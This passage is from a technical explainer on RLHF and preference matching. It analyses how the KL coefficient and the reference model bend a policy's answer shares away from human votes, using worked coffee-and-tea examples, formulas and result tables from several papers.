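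For the 10% reference, the vote and the reference cancel at a KL coefficient of ln(7/3)/ln 9, or 0.386. Above that value the reference outweighs the vote and tea leads, while below it coffee leads. A positive coefficient can make them cancel only when the vote and the reference favor different answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same condition for any two responses. The policy makes them equally likely when the gap in reward equals β times the gap in log-probability under the reference. In their example, one response earns a reward of 0.75 and has a reference log-probability of about −4.05. The other earns 1.0 but is rarer, at about −5.95, so the two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. When they optimized a policy on this small artificial problem, its preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. By the ratio formula, the better-rewarded response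 is about 0.8 times as likely as the other at 0.15, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and 10 billion times as likely at 0.01, practically eliminating the other response.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to argue that even perfect optimization of the objective often reduces variety. The optimum has a single peak when the penalty is weak and the rewards are unequal. It also has a single peak at any penalty strength when the rewards are equal but the reference is lopsided, because responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that is equally good. In the abstract of the published version, they state that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target.

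They tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. The formula explains why that number was usually 1. But the optimum would have preserved the starting odds, so the formula doesn't explain why the other number almost disappeared unless those odds were already extreme. The training process itself probably caused some of the collapse.

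### The coefficient that matches the vote

To match the vote, set $q = p$ and solve for β:

$$\beta_{\text{match}} = \frac{\ln(\text{preference odds})}{\ln(\text{preference odds}) - \ln(\text{reference odds})}.$$

For the 70/30 vote and the 10% reference, the matching β is 0.847/(0.847 + 2.197), or 0.278. A coefficient this low amplifies the vote's odds from 7/3 to 21, and the reference, which leans the other way, divides them by 9, bringing them back to 7/3. Small changes in β shift the result, with coffee getting 65% at β = 0.30 and 77% at 0.25.

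If the reference gives coffee 50%, the formula gives β = 1. If the reference gives coffee 60%, slightly below its share of the vote, the matching coefficient rises to 1.92. At 70%, the reference equals the vote and the denominator is zero, so only an infinite penalty, which forbids any change, keeps the policy at the vote. At 90%, the formula gives −0.63. A negative coefficient would reward the policy for moving away from its reference, and the formula for the optimum no longer applies.

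No positive β works in that last case because the reference already recommends coffee 90% of the time and the reward favors coffee, so every optimal policy recommends it more than 90% of the time. For a positive β to work, the reference must give the majority's answer a smaller share than the vote does.

The next table gives the matching coefficient for several votes and references. A dash means that no finite positive coefficient matches.

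| Vote | Reference gives the majority's answer 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 | – | – |
| 70/30 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.92 | – |
| 80/20 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.57 |
| 90/10 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.63 |

Developers normally set one coefficient for a whole training run, or adjust one over time, and apply it to every prompt. For a single β to match every vote, the reference would need a very particular shape. Rearranging the odds rule shows that for every pair of answers,

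$$\text{reference odds} = (\text{preference odds})^{\,1 - 1/\beta}.$$

When β is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the reference would have to favor the *less* popular answer on every divided question, and more strongly the more lopsided the vote. At β = 0.1, the exponent is −9, and matching the 70/30 vote would require a reference that recommends coffee about once in 2,050 answers, which no ordinary pretraining would produce. When β is above 1, the reference would need to be a flattened version of the vote. That is easier to imagine, but such a strong penalty leaves little room for the reward to improve anything else.

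The problem also arises within a single prompt. Suppose 50% of people prefer coffee, 30% tea and 20% juice, while the reference gives them probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Matching the ratio of coffee to tea requires β = 0.42. Matching the ratio of tea to juice requires β = 1, since the reference gives those two equal probability. No single coefficient matches both ratios.

### Other penalties keep the reference

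Xiao and colleagues considered whether a different divergence could remove this influence. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses drawn from the reference. For a smooth $f$, setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives, for every response with positive probability,

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; g\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

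where $g$ is the inverse of the derivative of $f$, and $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The choice of $f$ changes how the policy responds to reward. The reference probability still multiplies the result, so two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds under any such penalty.

Their formula leaves out $\lambda$. This doesn't affect the shares under the usual KL penalty, where $g$ is an exponential and the constant cancels in any ratio. Under other divergences it doesn't cancel, so the exact shares differ. The conclusion still holds because the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is present with or without $\lambda$.

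With the 70/30 vote and the 10% reference, the reversed KL penalty gives coffee 26.5% at β = 1 and 89.5% at β = 0.1, compared with 20.6% and 99.8% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty's shares are closer to 70% but still well off. Removing the reference's influence requires a different kind of objective, such as one that rewards the policy's own entropy.

### How skewed real references are

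Xiao and colleagues also measured reference odds in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt in a dataset, they generated two responses and divided the reference's probability for one by its total probability for both. This share would be 0.5 if the reference favored neither response. The measured shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's implied preference probabilities for the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

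They suggested response length as the cause but weren't sure. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length. If each token has a probability of about one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because small differences per token add up over any long text, so two responses of equal length can also differ enormously in probability. If the tokens of one 100-token response have an average log-probability of −0.9 and those of another −1.0, the first response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second.

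Xiao and colleagues take these measurements as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice. They argue that a reference share of 0 or 1 fixes the policy's share at 0 or 1, whatever the reward. That is strictly true only at those endpoints. At β = 0.1, a reference that recommends coffee 1% of the time still leads to 98% coffee. Their argument is stronger at β = 1, the value their theory requires, because a 70/30 vote then multiplies the odds by only 2.3, which is negligible next to 22,000.

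A more serious difficulty is that these odds compare two particular strings of text. Both responses in a pair may express the same opinion. Even when they don't, we can infer very little from their odds about how often the model expresses each opinion.

### Wordings and opinions

A reference model might recommend coffee half the time, always in the same sentence, and tea the other half, in one of a thousand equally likely paragraphs. The coffee sentence is then a thousand times as likely as any one tea paragraph, so comparing pairs of strings would show a huge skew toward coffee, even though users see the two drinks recommended equally often.

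To apply the odds rule to opinions, add up the reference's probability for every response that recommends coffee, and call the total $M_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})$. Do the same for tea. If the reward depends only on which drink a response recommends, every coffee response gets multiplied by the same factor, and the totals obey

$$\frac{M^*(\text{coffee})}{M^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{M_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{M_{\text{ref}}(\text{tea})}\; e^{(r_{\text{coffee}} - r_{\text{tea}})/\beta}.$$

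This has the same form as the rule for single responses. Within each opinion, the relative frequency of different wordings matches the reference. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) uses the same factorization for image generators. When the reward depends only on an image's meaning, the optimum changes how often each meaning occurs but not the step that turns a meaning into an image.

At β = 1, then, matching the vote on opinions requires the two opinions to have equal total probability under the reference model. The probabilities of individual strings can be very uneven, as they are in the lopsided coffee-and-tea model above, which gives exactly 70/30.

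A reference that is uniform over strings isn't sufficient either. As with the reworded coffee answer, the Plackett–Luce model gives an opinion a larger share when it has more wordings, and the optimal policy at β = 1 with a uniform reference does the same. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that a realistic model of choice would instead divide an opinion's share among its wordings.

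This makes the usual objection to β = 1 somewhat less decisive. Xiao and colleagues are right that no usable language model is uniform over all possible strings, since most strings are gibberish. But it is a much weaker requirement that the reference give two opinions equal total probability, and this may hold approximately for some questions. Whether it holds depends on how someone divides responses into opinions. A reference balanced between coffee and tea is unbalanced if green tea and black tea count as separate answers.

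Xu and colleagues think duplicates do little harm when people compare two responses at a time, as in most RLHF. Duplicates cause problems when people choose from larger sets. The researchers built queries containing one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and simulated raters, a large majority of whom preferred GPT-4's. The fitted reward model still scored GPT-3.5's responses higher, because the three similar responses split the majority's votes.

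In the coffee example, 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea. If they choose among one tea response and three interchangeable coffee responses, coffee's 70% splits into three shares of 23.3%, each smaller than tea's 30%, so tea gets the highest reward. With a reference balanced between the two drinks, coffee makes up 44% of the model's responses at β = 1 but only 7.5% at β = 0.1, because lowering the coefficient amplifies tea's advantage in reward.

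Real reward models also give different scores to different wordings of the same opinion. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a bound that allows for this. If every response on one side earns at least $\Delta$ more than every response on the other, the optimal odds between the two sides are at least $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times the reference odds. (Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so they write the bound differently.) A large enough gap therefore outweighs any opposite lean in the reference. Consistent with this, models they trained toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, came to favor that side even when they had started out leaning the other way. Most runs used unanimous training labels, though, so they don't test how a lean in the reference combines with divided labels.

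The bound requires a clean separation between the two sides. In practice the rewards probably overlap, since a well-written case for an unpopular view can beat a clumsy case for a popular one. The general formula replaces the single exponential for each opinion with an average, taken over the wordings the reference would use:

$$M^*(o) \;\propto\; M_{\text{ref}}(o)\;\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

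At a small β, the best-rewarded wordings dominate this average. Suppose the reference is balanced between coffee and tea, and every coffee response has a reward of 0.85. Nine in ten tea responses have a reward of 0, and the tenth is unusually charming and has a reward of 1.5. Given a random response of each kind, 66% of people would choose coffee. The optimal policy recommends coffee 63% of the time at β = 1, close to that share. At β = 0.1 it recommends coffee only 1.5% of the time and nearly always gives one of the charming tea responses instead. With real text, a low coefficient therefore amplifies the opinion with the best available wording, which may not be the majority's.

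When questions have fixed answer options, researchers can directly measure how skewed a model's opinions are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large social surveys. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For three of the four models, the median collision probability was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human one. On a question that splits people 70/30, a ratio of 1.6 would correspond to a model that gives one of the answers about 96% of the time, though the ratio doesn't show which one. The models may also have already gone through some preference training, so they aren't necessarily representative of the models RLHF starts from. Still, the results suggest that real references can be heavily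 skewed on opinions as well as on strings.

The skew isn't universal, since on programming problems the same four models ranged from less varied than human programmers to more varied. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the collision probability close to the human level on all three surveys. That is a good place to stop for someone who wants to match the vote, because running RLHF afterward with a reward fitted to the same population's preferences would count the vote twice.

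### When raters prefer familiar text

So far the vote and the reference have been independent, so the reference could lean either way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they tend to lean the same way. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and a pretrained model gives high probability to exactly that kind of text. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the votes "typicality bias" and model it as a term in the reward:

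$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does its job, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. (They also include a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the extra term into another power of the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

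When $\alpha = 0$, the optimal policy is the usual one. When $\alpha$ is positive, the optimal policy raises the reference odds between equally good responses to a power greater than one instead of preserving them. A low KL coefficient makes the distortion worse because it increases $\alpha/\beta$.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and uses a regression to test whether raters found the more probable response more helpful. It finds that they did, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07.

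Suppose these numbers are taken at face value, coffee and another drink are equally good, and the reference gives coffee 90%. With $\alpha = 0.57$, familiarity alone produces a vote of 78/22 for coffee. The reference favors coffee more than the voters do, so no positive β can match the vote. At β = 1 the policy recommends coffee 97% of the time. The same thing happens for any two equally good answers when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Cases where the reference leans against the majority and a low coefficient restores the balance would then be the exception.

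The estimates of $\alpha$ can't go directly into the formula because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for one-word answers. For two responses of 200 tokens each, converting between them divides $\alpha$ by 200, so the exponent on the reference is about 1.03 at β = 0.1. Without the conversion, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7.

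A small exponent can still have a large effect, because the log-probabilities of long responses differ widely. The size of the effect is easier to judge from the regression, where being one standard deviation more typical multiplied the odds that raters preferred a response by 1.42 to 1.47. If the reward model captures that preference, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raises this factor to the tenth power, so 1.42 becomes about 33. That multiplies any advantage the response already had in the reference.

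In Zhang and colleagues' formula, typicality bias enters through $\alpha/\beta$, so the same votes do much more harm under a weak KL penalty than under a strong one. The formula therefore doesn't support the sharp contrast they draw between their explanation, which places the cause in the data, and earlier work that blamed the algorithm.

It is also unclear how much of the measured taste is for familiarity. In a broader check that didn't control for quality, five base models gave higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, one of which was labeled by GPT-4 instead of people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective, and that raising the sampling temperature makes text incoherent more than it makes it novel. Matching the HelpSteer pairs on correctness rules out factual errors as an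 explanation, but a correct response can still be clumsy or hard to follow. If raters were partly rejecting bad writing, $\alpha$ overstates how much they would favor the more familiar of two well-written answers.

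## The case for matching the odds, and objectives that do it

Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. argue that a model should match the vote, at least on questions where people reasonably disagree. People consult language models on contested subjects, and the models generate a significant share of the text online. In the imagined survey on income inequality, 55% of people favored a higher minimum wage. If a model gives that answer 99% of the time, its users will almost never see the answers the other 45% would have given. Slocum et al. fear that this reinforces the dominant view. Xiao et al. worry that minority views could drop out entirely from decisions made with a model's help.

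A better reward model wouldn't fix this. Xiao and colleagues distinguish bias caused by the training objective from bias caused by unrepresentative raters or a badly fitted reward. Even with a perfectly fitted reward and a reference policy that favors neither option, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 picks coffee 99.98% of the time, though the vote was 70/30. They say stopping training early helps somewhat, but training still moves the policy toward the wrong target.

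They ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, because matching people's answers in arithmetic would reproduce their mistakes. But their objective treats every prompt the same, so a developer would have to separate the contested questions from the factual ones.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to problems with correct answers. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that has collapsed onto constructions will fail at a problem that needs coordinates, however many attempts it gets.

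Matching also makes a policy less sensitive to small changes in the vote. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a KL penalty, an answer goes from never appearing to always appearing when its support rises from 49% to 51%. Under the odds rule with an even reference, the same rise in support increases the answer's share from 40% to 60% at β = 0.1, and from 49% to 51% at β = 1.

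This sensitivity gives people a reason to lie. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank three options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Unpenalized RLHF always gives A, but if the 45% group pretends to like A least, it always gives B. With β = 1, a uniform reference and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, we calculate that the same lie raises B's share only from about 40% to 43%.

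### The regularizer that gives matching

Xiao and colleagues asked what should replace the KL penalty if the optimal policy is to be preference matching whatever the rewards are. Call the unknown term $R$, and let it depend on the probability that the policy gives a response. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + R(\pi(y))\big].$$

As in the earlier derivation, a Lagrange multiplier keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives, for every response,

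$$r(y) + R(\pi(y)) + \pi(y)R'(\pi(y)) = \text{constant}.$$

A preference-matching policy has probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this removes the reward from the equation:

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + c.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

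The last two terms make no difference to the optimum. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's score. The average of $C_2/\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,C_2/\pi(y)$, which is $C_2$ times the number of possible responses, again the same for every policy. That leaves $-\log\pi$, whose average is the entropy, so the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi).$$

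Like the RLHF objective earlier, this objective can be rewritten as a constant minus the KL divergence from the policy to the preference-matching distribution, so its only optimum is a policy equal to that distribution.

To compare this with the usual penalty, we can split the latter into two parts:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

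The first part is an entropy bonus, with the right weight when β = 1. The second part favors whatever the reference already favors, so it is harmless only if the reference is uniform. Xiao and colleagues prove that the KL penalty still fails to match preferences in general, even if $R$ can vary from response to response. This is compatible with the earlier finding that β = 0.278 matches the 70/30 vote from a 10% reference, because the theorem requires a regularizer that works for every vote and every reference.

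Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy bonuses with adjustable weights. To match the preference odds, the weight has to be one, provided the rewards are in log-odds units. Xiao and colleagues also give a formula for choice models that replace the exponential with some other increasing function. Its proof assumes that rescaling the probabilities shifts every reward by the same amount, which is true of the exponential but not of increasing functions in general. The result for the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models doesn't depend on that assumption.

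### Why the text fell apart

When Xiao and colleagues trained language models on this objective, the text no longer read like human writing. They measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343.56 after training with the entropy bonus. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose less, from 5.48 to 7.15, but one of its sample outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over.

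They attribute the gibberish to the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under the Plackett–Luce formula, each string's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, and a huge number of tiny probabilities can add up to nearly 1. Suppose one string in 10¹⁸ is meaningful. Gibberish then makes up most of the output unless its rewards are at least 41 below those of meaningful text, a gap that corresponds to preference odds of 10¹⁸ to 1. Reward models are trained on readable responses, so they don't learn to score gibberish that low. The term with $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which distorts the preference proportions, had also been keeping the model's output in recognizable language.

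This explains the OPT result better than it explains the repeated "thank". A policy close to the optimum would produce varied gibberish, since repeating one word adds very little entropy. Training on Llama probably went wrong in some other way as well.

### Matching only among plausible responses

To repair the text, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy bonus only to responses that the reference finds plausible. Call the threshold τ. If the reference gives a response a probability of at least τ, the regularizer is $-\log\pi(y)$. Otherwise it is the ordinary KL term with β = 1. The optimal policy is then

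$$\pi^*(y) \propto \begin{cases} e^{r(y)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge \tau,\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Plausible responses match the vote among themselves, while the reference's low probabilities keep gibberish rare. The researchers call this method conditional preference-matching RLHF.

In the coffee-and-tea example with a 10% reference for coffee, a threshold of 0.05 includes both answers, and the policy recommends coffee exactly 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 excludes coffee and reduces its share to 19%, slightly worse than the 20.6% from standard RLHF at β = 1. The method therefore matches the vote only if every answer that matters clears the threshold.

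The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are very high for the probability of a whole response. At most three responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, and a 100-token response reaches 0.3 only if its tokens have an average probability of about 99%. The experiments presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens, whereas the theorem is about whole responses.

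Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. To measure matching, they computed the share that the language model gave to each of two responses to every test prompt, counting only those two. They did the same with the reward model's scores, then averaged the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, which is zero for a perfect match.

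These are the results at β = 1, the value their theory requires.

| Model and method | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Length in tokens | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional, τ = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional, τ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
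| Llama-2-7B, conditional, τ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional, τ = 0.1 | 1.10 | 20.82 | 256 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional, τ = 0.3 | 0.97 | 7.94 | 257 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional, τ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 | 1.57 | 0.03 |

The conditional method came closer to the reward model's shares in every run at β = 1. On Llama the divergence fell by 30%, from 2.23 to 1.57, and perplexity stayed below 6.

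The remaining divergence is large. A policy that is certain of one response has a divergence of 1.57 if the reward model gives that response a share of only 21%. By comparison, a policy that gives two responses equal probability has a divergence of 0.09 if the reward model splits them 70/30. A few extreme pairs may account for much of the average, but these models are far from matching the reward model's proportions.

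The standard runs are also a weak comparison, because they had barely moved from the reference. The KL divergence rounds to zero on OPT and is 0.01 on Llama, apparently per token, which comes to about 1 over a whole response. The same researchers had found that when the reference's probabilities for two responses are rescaled to sum to one, each is often near 0 or 1. Most of the 2.23 was therefore probably there before reinforcement learning started.

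The results at other coefficients are harder to interpret. In those runs, Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by β before computing the shares the model was supposed to match. At β = 0.1, a fitted vote of 70/30 therefore becomes a target of 99.98%, the same amplified share they object to elsewhere. They argue that a fitted reward is imperfect and that dividing it by β may bring it closer to the true one, but their experiments don't check this against human votes. The largest improvement they report, 41%, comes from OPT at β = 0.1.

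Although the method adds an entropy bonus, entropy was lower in all 18 conditional runs, across both models and three coefficients, than in the standard run with the same coefficient. The researchers suggest that the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. At β = 1, responses also more than doubled in length, reaching about 256 tokens in several runs, probably because $-\log\pi(y)$ grows with every token, so a policy can increase its bonus by producing longer responses. A user who asked one of these models for a drink suggestion might get a longer answer but no more variety in the drinks suggested.

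### Separate weights for entropy and for the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but let developers control its influence separately. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference, $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, minus the policy's own entropy. Standard RLHF gives both the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α for typicality bias in the previous section):

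$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The same algebra as before gives the optimal policy,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

and for two responses the odds rule becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

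Setting α = β recovers standard RLHF. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the matching objective that Xiao and colleagues derived. With α = 1 and a small positive β, the policy reflects the vote's odds in full and the reference's odds only weakly. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference recommends coffee 10% of the time, the reference odds of 1/9 become (1/9)^0.1, or 0.80. Multiplying by 7/3, the odds from the 70/30 vote, gives 1.87, so the policy recommends coffee 65% of the time. With the same vote and reference, standard RLHF gives 20.6% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.1.

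The next table keeps β at 0.1 and varies α. The first three rows show coffee's share, and the last shows the share for a higher minimum wage in the survey.

| Case | α = 0.1 (standard) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 vote, reference 10% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 65.2% |
| 70/30 vote, reference 50% | 99.98% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 70% |
| 70/30 vote, reference 90% | 99.998% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 74.4% |
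| 55% survey option, uniform reference | 99.996% | 99.2% | 88.3% | 55% |

Weakening the reference also weakens its protection against bad text. If a stray token makes a response a million times less likely under the reference, the response's weight falls by that same factor when α = β, but by a factor of only about four when α = 1 and β = 0.1. There are thousands of possible stray tokens at every step.

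The entropy bonus also favors opinions that have many wordings. The reference in the earlier example recommends coffee half the time, in a single sentence, and tea half the time, in one of a thousand equally likely paragraphs. Standard RLHF at β = 1 turned the 70/30 vote into exactly 70% coffee. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives coffee only 0.5%, because each of the thousand tea paragraphs keeps a substantial weight. Pure preference matching gives coffee 0.2%. Both methods match the vote between individual strings but nearly eliminate the majority's opinion. Real opinions rarely differ this much in how many wordings they have, but a developer can't assume that an entropy bonus over strings will match the proportions of opinions.

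### Testing Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues trained their models with a DPO-like loss, so they didn't need a separate reward model. The optimal policy is the DPO policy with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. They call α/β a global temperature because it acts on whole responses, whereas the ordinary sampling temperature acts on one token at a time.

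Ordinary temperature can change which of two responses is more likely, which global temperature never does. Suppose a model starts 60% of its responses with word A, followed by one of five equally likely endings, and 40% with word B, followed by one of four equally likely endings. Each response starting with A has a probability of 12%, and each starting with B has a probability of 10%. An ordinary temperature of 2 flattens the split between A and B to 55/45, so each A response falls to 11.0% and each B response rises to 11.2%.

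For the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences between chatbot responses, with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the texts, and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. They compared each of these three measures with three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with ordinary temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

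One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member. The model trained with standard DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Sampling at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 produced more names but also fragments of computer code, while a global temperature of 2 added variety with much less damage to the text.

With β = 0.1, a global temperature of 2 means α = 0.2. By the formula, a policy at that setting still gives the 55% survey option 99.2% of the time, almost exactly the outcome that Slocum and colleagues warn about. The varied stories therefore don't show that the model would represent divided opinions fairly. In a more relevant test, the researchers generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had a language model rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. The ratings were more spread out at a global temperature of 2 than under standard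 DPO, but the researchers didn't compare the share of each opinion with that in any human population.

The second experiment gave models up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. It used another version of Mistral-7B and two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and the harder MATH. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

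| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, ordinary temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K medium, 1 attempt | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
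| GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |

Extra variety helped on hard problems with many attempts, as the geometry example suggests. Standard DPO was better on medium problems and much better on a single attempt. The best temperature also differed between the two hard sets, and a temperature of 1.2 did worse than standard DPO on GSM8K. With min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on the hard MATH problems. At these temperatures α is only 0.11 or 0.12, so the formula still turns a 70/30 vote into more than 99.9% for the majority choice. The experiment therefore supports a small increase in entropy but doesn't test matching.

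The third experiment measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than the starting model, with similar accuracy. These questions have correct answers, so the result concerns confidence in facts, but it suggests that α controls how sharply a trained model concentrates its probability, as the formula predicts.

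Full matching requires α = 1, which is a global temperature of 10 when β = 0.1. The first experiment went beyond that, to 11, and the output never became mostly nonsense. But quality declined as the temperature rose, and Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between standard training and full matching. They suspect that some of the disagreement among raters is noise, which a policy shouldn't reproduce.

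### When groups rank the options differently

Both methods match the proportions implied by the reward model, which can misrepresent the population when there are three or more options. One set of rewards then has to summarize every pairwise vote, and Slocum and colleagues' guarantee for several options assumes that the Plackett–Luce model holds. With only two options, the fitted vote split equals the actual one.

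*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five voters choosing a color. Three of them rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. If raters compare all pairs equally often, we calculate that the best Bradley–Terry fit implies shares of 51% for red, 38% for blue and 11% for green. A preference-matching policy would reproduce those shares, even though 60% of the voters prefer blue to red and none ranks green first.

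Red comes first because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Red wins 40% of its comparisons with blue and all of its comparisons with green, for an average of 70%. Blue wins 60% against each, for an average of 60%. The ranking also depends on which comparisons raters make. If they had compared only blue and red, blue would have had the higher reward. Some people may prefer to have red first, since Borda scores favor widely acceptable compromises and red is nobody's last choice, but this outcome doesn't match people's first choices.

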